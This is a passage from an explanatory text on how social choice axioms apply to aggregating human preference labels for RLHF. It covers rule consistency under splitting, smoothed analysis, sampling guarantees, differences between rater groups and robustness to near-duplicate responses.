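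In the first group, giving a the higher score goes against the 40% of raters who prefer b. In the second, every rater leans towards a, so giving b the higher score would go against everyone's usual preference. Both groups produce the same labels, so we can't tell from the labels whether the Pareto condition applies.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data. They assume that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on her first once her lasting tendency is accounted for. A real rater may remember her first answer and repeat it, which would make a wavering rater look like one with a firm opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' answers range from stable preferences to responses with no preference behind them, and that the field lacks tools to tell them apart.

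Even so, lasting disagreement is probably common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two data sets in which several raters judged each pair. In one of them, raters disagreed on 24% of the examples, not counting cases where they reported only ties or slight preferences.

### Which axioms the labels can test

The developer knows every score, so to check the Pareto condition she needs to find pairs on which all her raters agree and see whether the scores rank any of those pairs the other way. With 100 raters, she needs a judgement from all 100 on the same pair. If each rater has a consistent ranking, she can infer some of these judgements, since someone who prefers x to z and z to y must prefer x to y. The condition does not apply to a pair if even one rater disagrees, but a single dissenting label might be a mistake, so she may have to ask that rater again.

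Three labels per pair are far too few to show that all raters agree. If raters split 60–40, three of them chosen at random will all agree 28% of the time. If 59 randomly chosen raters agree, the developer can be 95% confident that less than 5% of a large pool dissents. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 raters, and no sample short of the whole pool can prove that nobody dissents. Dai and Fleisig's version of the condition covers raters and responses that the developer has never seen, so she could check it only by using a model of the raters' preferences.

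Majority consistency is easier to check because it depends only on which response most raters prefer. Checking it may still take more labels than developers expect. If raters split 60–40, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will prefer the less popular response 35% of the time, compared with about 2% for 101 raters.

Whether the rule satisfies anonymity depends on how the developer assigned comparisons to raters. The loss treats all labels alike, so if two raters judged the same pairs, exchanging their opinions doesn't change the scores. But if one rater judged 500 pairs and another judged five, the first contributes more labels, and exchanging their opinions could change the scores. To test independence, monotonicity and strategy-proofness, the developer needs scores from a second set of labels, which she can get by running the code again on those labels.

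The Pareto condition is easiest to check when there are few voters and each of them judges everything. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest treating written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, as the voters. A developer can then have every pair in her data judged under each principle, which takes only three labels per pair. If a response does better on all three principles and still gets a lower score, she has found a violation. But because the voters are principles, passing the check would not show that the scores respect the unanimous preferences of the people who applied those principles.

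## Splitting, resampling and retraining on one set of raters

A developer who can run the aggregation code can make more profiles from the one she has. She can split her raters in half, leave some out, add noise to their answers or show them more responses, then see what the code does with each new profile. Unlike the outsider who watched overlapping committees, she does not have to wait for another decision.

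### Picking the rule that agrees with itself

Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, use splitting to choose an aggregation rule. Their method, Aggregation by Consistency, starts from a list of acceptable rules and has three steps:

1. Put each voter at random into one of two groups.
2. Apply every rule on the list to each group separately, and measure how much its two rankings disagree.
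3. Pick the rule with the least disagreement, averaged over random splits.

As a formula, the method picks the rule f on the list that minimises

E[KT(f(σ₁), f(σ₂))]

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two groups' profiles and E is the average over splits. KT is a distance between rankings. It adds 1 for each pair of alternatives that the rankings put in opposite orders, and ½ for each pair that at least one of them ties.

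The list has to exclude rules that ignore the voters. If a group's statutes require the rule to always return b over a over c, both halves of every split produce that ranking, and no other rule could score higher. Berker and colleagues exclude such rules by admitting only neutral and anonymous ones. A rule that always declares a complete tie is neutral and anonymous, but it can't get a perfect score because ties earn only half a point.

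The five people who hold P can be split into two groups in 32 ways. Averaged over these splits, the disagreement is 1.06 for plurality, 1.13 for the Borda count and 1.5 for the complete tie, so the method picks plurality. The difference between the plurality and Borda averages comes entirely from the splits that leave person 4 or 5 alone in a group. On those splits the Borda count reverses two pairs, while plurality reverses one and ties another. A tie counts as half a reversal here; if it counted as more than 0.6, the method would pick the Borda count.

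### Which axioms the method meets

Berker and colleagues also state axioms for methods that pick rules. *Reversal symmetry* requires that if all voters reverse their rankings, the method must reverse the point scheme it picks, so plurality would become veto, which ranks alternatives by how few last places they have. *Plurality-shuffling consistency* applies to profiles where every order of the places after first is equally common, so only first places carry information. The method must pick plurality for these profiles if there are enough voters and no ties in first places. Aggregation by Consistency meets both axioms. Methods that pick whichever rule gives voters the most total utility fail the shuffling axiom, whatever the utility function.

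Under *union consistency*, a method that picks some of the same rules for two separate groups must pick exactly those shared rules when the groups merge. Aggregation by Consistency fails this axiom, but so does every anonymous method that meets the other two.

If every rule on the list elects the Condorcet winner, so does any method that picks from the list, because one can check Condorcet consistency one profile at a time. Monotonicity links two profiles, and the method may use a different rule at each. In an example from Berker and colleagues, the list contains only plurality and veto, and the electorate is large:

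| Share of voters | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | a, b, c, d | b, a, c, d |
| 10% | d, c, a, b | d, c, b, a |
| 10% | d, c, a, b | unchanged |
| 10% | b, a, c, d | unchanged |
| 30% | c, a, b, d | unchanged |
| 30% | d, b, a, c | unchanged |

A fifth of the voters move b up, and b falls from second place to third, even though both rules on the list, plurality and veto, are monotonic. Before the change, a and b have equally many first places, so plurality is unstable and the method picks veto, which ranks a over b over c over d. Afterwards, a and b have equally many last places, so the method picks plurality, which ranks d over c over b over a. Berker and colleagues prove that no anonymous method with reversal symmetry can rule out such a fall.

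### Elections, telescopes and races

Berker and colleagues tried the method on 25 American local elections held between 2008 and 2012, all of which used instant runoff. In 21 of them, some rule gave the same ranking in both halves on all ten splits, though the rule varied between elections. In a few elections, instant runoff was the least consistent rule they tested. They had already left out ten elections in which every rule was perfectly consistent, because the method cannot choose between rules that are equally consistent.

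They also used reviewers' scores for 119 proposals to use a telescope. They split each proposal's six to eight scores in half and measured the disagreement between the two resulting rankings, on a scale where unrelated rankings would average 0.5. The disagreement was 0.364 when they ranked proposals by mean score, 0.371 by median, 0.409 by highest score alone and 0.444 by lowest alone. This is good evidence against funding proposals because one reviewer is enthusiastic. Even the best method's disagreement was closer to 0.5 than to zero, which is a little alarming.

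For Formula One, each race counts as a voter. The sport changed its points scheme in 2003 and 2010, and both changes made a season's ranking more consistent between random halves of its races. The newer schemes also did better when applied to the older seasons. For the Olympics, simply counting medals was much more consistent than the standard voting rules.

In simulations where rankings were noisy copies of a true one, the most consistent rule also produced the ranking closest to the truth. This supports the method when disagreement is mostly error. When people want different things, there may be no true ranking, and consistency only means that another sample of similar people would probably produce a similar result.

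A rule can be stable without being fair. Suppose 3,000 people rank a over b over c and 2,000 rank b over c over a, the same proportions as at P. On almost every split, plurality puts a first in both halves and the Borda count puts b first in both. Both rules are almost perfectly consistent, so consistency doesn't settle whether a or b should win.

Splitting P also cannot expose the Borda count's violation of independence. Everyone in the resulting groups ranks a over b over c or b over c over a, so anyone who prefers b to a also puts c between them. No two groups of the same people can therefore differ about c while agreeing about a and b. Exposing the violation requires rankings that nobody at P holds, such as those of persons 4 and 5 at Q.

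### Adding noise to a profile

One way to get new rankings is to disturb the existing ones at random. In *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022) build on Lirong Xia's work on whether violations of an axiom survive a little noise. An adversary chooses the starting rankings, and then each one changes at random, independently of the others. A rule *smoothed-satisfies* an axiom if the chance of a violation goes to zero as the number of voters grows, whatever the starting rankings. It *smoothed-violates* the axiom if, for some starting rankings, the chance of a violation goes to one under any small enough amount of noise.

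Flanigan and colleagues studied point schemes, including plurality and the Borda count, and three rules based on pairwise votes. Any of these rules that violates independence, Condorcet consistency or a form of reinforcement also smoothed-violates that property. The violations fill whole regions of similar profiles, so a small change to a profile in one of these regions usually produces another violation. If each person in the group of 5,000 had a one in ten chance of switching to a random ranking, the Borda count would almost certainly still choose b, and would still switch to a if everyone then moved c to last place.

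Strategy-proofness, by contrast, usually becomes harder to violate as the group grows. At P, b leads by one point, so person 1 can get a chosen by falsely ranking c over b. In the group of 5,000, b leads by 1,000 points, so 1,000 people would have to tell the same lie. A few liars can change the winner only when the profile is close to a tie, and noise makes near-ties unlikely in a large electorate. Flanigan and colleagues prove that, for essentially every standard voting rule, the chance that a group much smaller than the square root of the number of voters can change the result goes to zero as the electorate grows. The theorem also covers small groups that abstain and failures of monotonicity.

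How many voters this takes depends on the kind of noise. Under *Mallows noise*, a ranking's probability is proportional to φᵈ, where d is the number of pairs on which it differs from the person's original ranking and φ is between 0 and 1, so large changes of opinion are very rare. With six alternatives, if φ falls from 1/5 to 1/10, doubling the number of voters is enough to keep the chance of avoiding a tie for first place from falling under plurality or the Borda count, but under veto the number must grow at least 16-fold. If everyone ranks a and b in the top two places, they tie under veto until noise moves one of them to the bottom of somebody's ranking.

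The noise also has to be independent from person to person. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions change raters' judgements in correlated ways. If tired raters all start to favour shorter answers, their errors do not cancel out, and these theorems no longer apply.

### How often a rule fails

*The probability of satisfying axioms* draws profiles from a probability distribution instead of having an adversary choose them. For an interprofile axiom, it draws two or more profiles together and checks whether the rule's outputs together satisfy the axiom. The result depends on the distribution. The table below gives the chance that a rule fails to choose the Condorcet winner with five independently drawn rankings and alphabetical tie-breaking. A Condorcet winner always exists in both cases.

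| How each person draws a ranking | Borda count fails | Plurality fails |
|---|---|---|
| a over b over c 60%, b over c over a 40% | 35% | 0% |
| a over b over c 40%, c over b over a 40%, b over c over a 20% | 3% | 23% |

People will prefer plurality if they expect the first kind of electorate and the Borda count if they expect the other. If one rule's failures are a subset of another's, it does at least as well under every distribution, but this is unusual. *The probability of satisfying axioms* suggests calculating the rates under several plausible distributions and comparing the rules' best and worst results. It also accepts that there may be too little evidence to rank them.

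Berker and colleagues found the same dependence when they tested their method. With at least ten alternatives, it violated union consistency and monotonicity less than 5% of the time on real elections and on almost all kinds of simulated data. The exception was monotonicity when every ranking was equally likely. Few real electorates are like that, so the exception may not matter much, but people often use that distribution when they have no better idea which to use.

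### Learning from a sample of raters

A developer usually cares about a much larger population than the raters she hired. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, treats her labels as a random sample of people and issues. Each issue has two options, such as two responses to a prompt, and the trained system amounts to one choice on every issue. Qiu proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of sampled judgements that any learnable set of choices agrees with is within ε of its share in the whole population, provided the number of judgements is at least

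(c/ε²) · V · (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

where c is some constant. V is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of issues on which the system could learn every possible pattern of choices.

If the developer had fixed the choices in advance, 738 judgements would be enough to estimate the share of judgements they agree with to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. But she trains the system to fit the labels, and a flexible system can fit chance patterns in the sample, which V accounts for. The theorem implies that the choices that agree with the most sampled judgements are within 2ε of the best available for the population.

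This guarantee is useful, but it covers only the population the sample came from. If a company hires raters from two countries, the theorem does not cover people in a third. Agreement is also an average. If 10% of people disagree with everyone else on every issue, a system that always sides with the majority agrees with 90% of judgements but none of that minority's, and a larger sample would not change this.

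More data doesn't remove Arrow's conflict either. Qiu proves that if issues have three or more options and every combination of group rankings is allowed, no rule that learns from such samples can satisfy a convergence condition and probabilistic versions of the Pareto and independence conditions all at once.

### Changing the raters

The simplest check is to leave out one rater at a time. At P, leaving out person 4 or 5 makes a rank first in the fitted scores instead of b. If any other person is left out, b stays first. In the pool of 5,000, the developer would have to drop more than 500 of the 2,000 raters who prefer b, and none of the others, for a to rank first. These figures, like the results on misreporting, hold only where fitted scores match the Borda count. Because few raters in a real pool judge any one response, a single careless or dishonest rater can matter more than you would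 expect from the size of the pool.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated responses to five prompts about gender on scales such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Raters of the same response gave different ratings about 85% of the time. The researchers then trained seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups of participants. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

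| Training ratings from | Compared with | Quality measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Conservatives | emotional awareness | 5.0 points |
| White participants | Black participants | emotional awareness | 4.7 points |
| Women | Men | toxicity | 3.4 points |

In each row, the models trained on the group in the first column did better. The differences are modest, and people within each group also disagreed a lot. Agreement about toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A developer who repeats the experiment should therefore also train on two random halves of the same group, to see how much of a difference comes just from which individuals took part.

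How the researchers combined the ratings had a larger effect than whose ratings they used. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict for each response, and a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a yes-or-no one. Comparing all ratings with majority verdicts tests the choice of rule more directly than comparing women's ratings with men's, because it applies two rules to the same ratings rather than one rule to different ratings.

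### Adding near-duplicate responses

A developer can also keep the same raters and change the list of responses. Language models often produce several nearly identical answers, and Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding such copies to the data can substantially change the rewards that standard fitting produces.

For example, suppose the developer adds three near-copies of a to profile P, and raters choose evenly between a and its copies. They still prefer a to b by three to two, and all five still prefer b to c. If every pair gets equally many comparisons, a now wins 2.7 of its five contests on average and b wins 2.6, so a scores higher, although b scored higher before the copies were added. No rater changed her mind about a, b or c, but b now loses three to two against four responses instead of one.

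Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others. If a and its copies shared the weight of one response, b would lead again. They prove that this prevents near-copies from having a large effect, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* states a similar result for cases where raters' choices change only gradually as responses change. In a small experiment with one prompt and language models as raters, adding near-copies affected the standard scores significantly more than the weighted ones. But the method depends on a measure of similarity between texts, and a poor measure may treat two answers that differ by the word "not" as copies.

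### What a rerun leaves open

| Test | What it can settle | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting or leaving out raters | whether the result depends on which of these raters took part | other raters would resemble them |
| Adding noise | whether a violation survives small errors | errors are independent |
| Failure rates | how often a rule violates an axiom | the distribution of profiles |
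| Sampling guarantee | how well agreement with the sample carries over to the population | the sample is random |
| Training on another group | how much the choice of group changes the model | the group speaks for the people who matter |
| Adding near-copies | whether the mix of responses drives the scores | the added responses really are copies |

The code will produce scores for any labels, including those of an imaginary rater who prefers the wrong answer to every sum, so the developer cannot learn from the scores whether such a person exists. Ali and colleagues avoid this problem because they used ratings from real people, but a developer who invents a profile like Q needs some independent reason to think that people could hold it.

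A rerun also doesn't show which result is right. Men in the study rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, so the model trained on women's ratings may be appropriately careful or too cautious. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that the answer depends on what raters are for. If they stand in for the system's designers, a pool that resembles the designers is not a defect. If they have authority because the system will affect people like them, a representative pool is part of what makes the result fair.

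Even the average of two raters' preferences can be impossible to determine from their combined choices. Suppose one rater values x 10 points more than y, the other values it 1 point less, and both choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Together they choose x about 63% of the time, and the average gap is 4.5. If the first rater's gap were 100, they would still choose x about 63% of the time, but the average gap would be 49.5. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from such comparisons, however many the developer collects.

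### Are stability and failure rates enough?

A practical developer may reply that she has to pick some rule and would rather have one whose results do not depend on which raters happened to be working that week. Berker and colleagues add, reasonably, that a fixed method for picking rules makes it harder for powerful people to change the rules in their own favour. If a model's behaviour changes when the developer swaps one half of her raters for the other, she cannot give users a good reason for that behaviour. It is sensible to demand stability of any rule, and testing for it can expose a bad one, as the telescope scores show.

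But someone still has to choose the list of rules, the distance between rankings and the distribution of profiles. At P, a small change in the penalty for ties changed the rule.

Low failure rates can also hide what people object to in a rule. Flanigan and colleagues describe a rule that always chooses person 1's favourite, except at one arbitrary profile. That exception means it is not a dictatorship by Arrow's definition. The rule also smoothed-satisfies independence and a weak form of the Pareto condition, which requires an alternative to win if everyone ranks it first. It therefore escapes Arrow's theorem by these measures, yet person 1 gets her way almost every time. Flanigan and colleagues consider the definition defective and propose a stricter one, under which a rule fails at any profile where person 1 would get her favourite however she changed her ranking. They based this change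 on their existing view that nobody should have so much power, since the failure rates alone could not have justified it.
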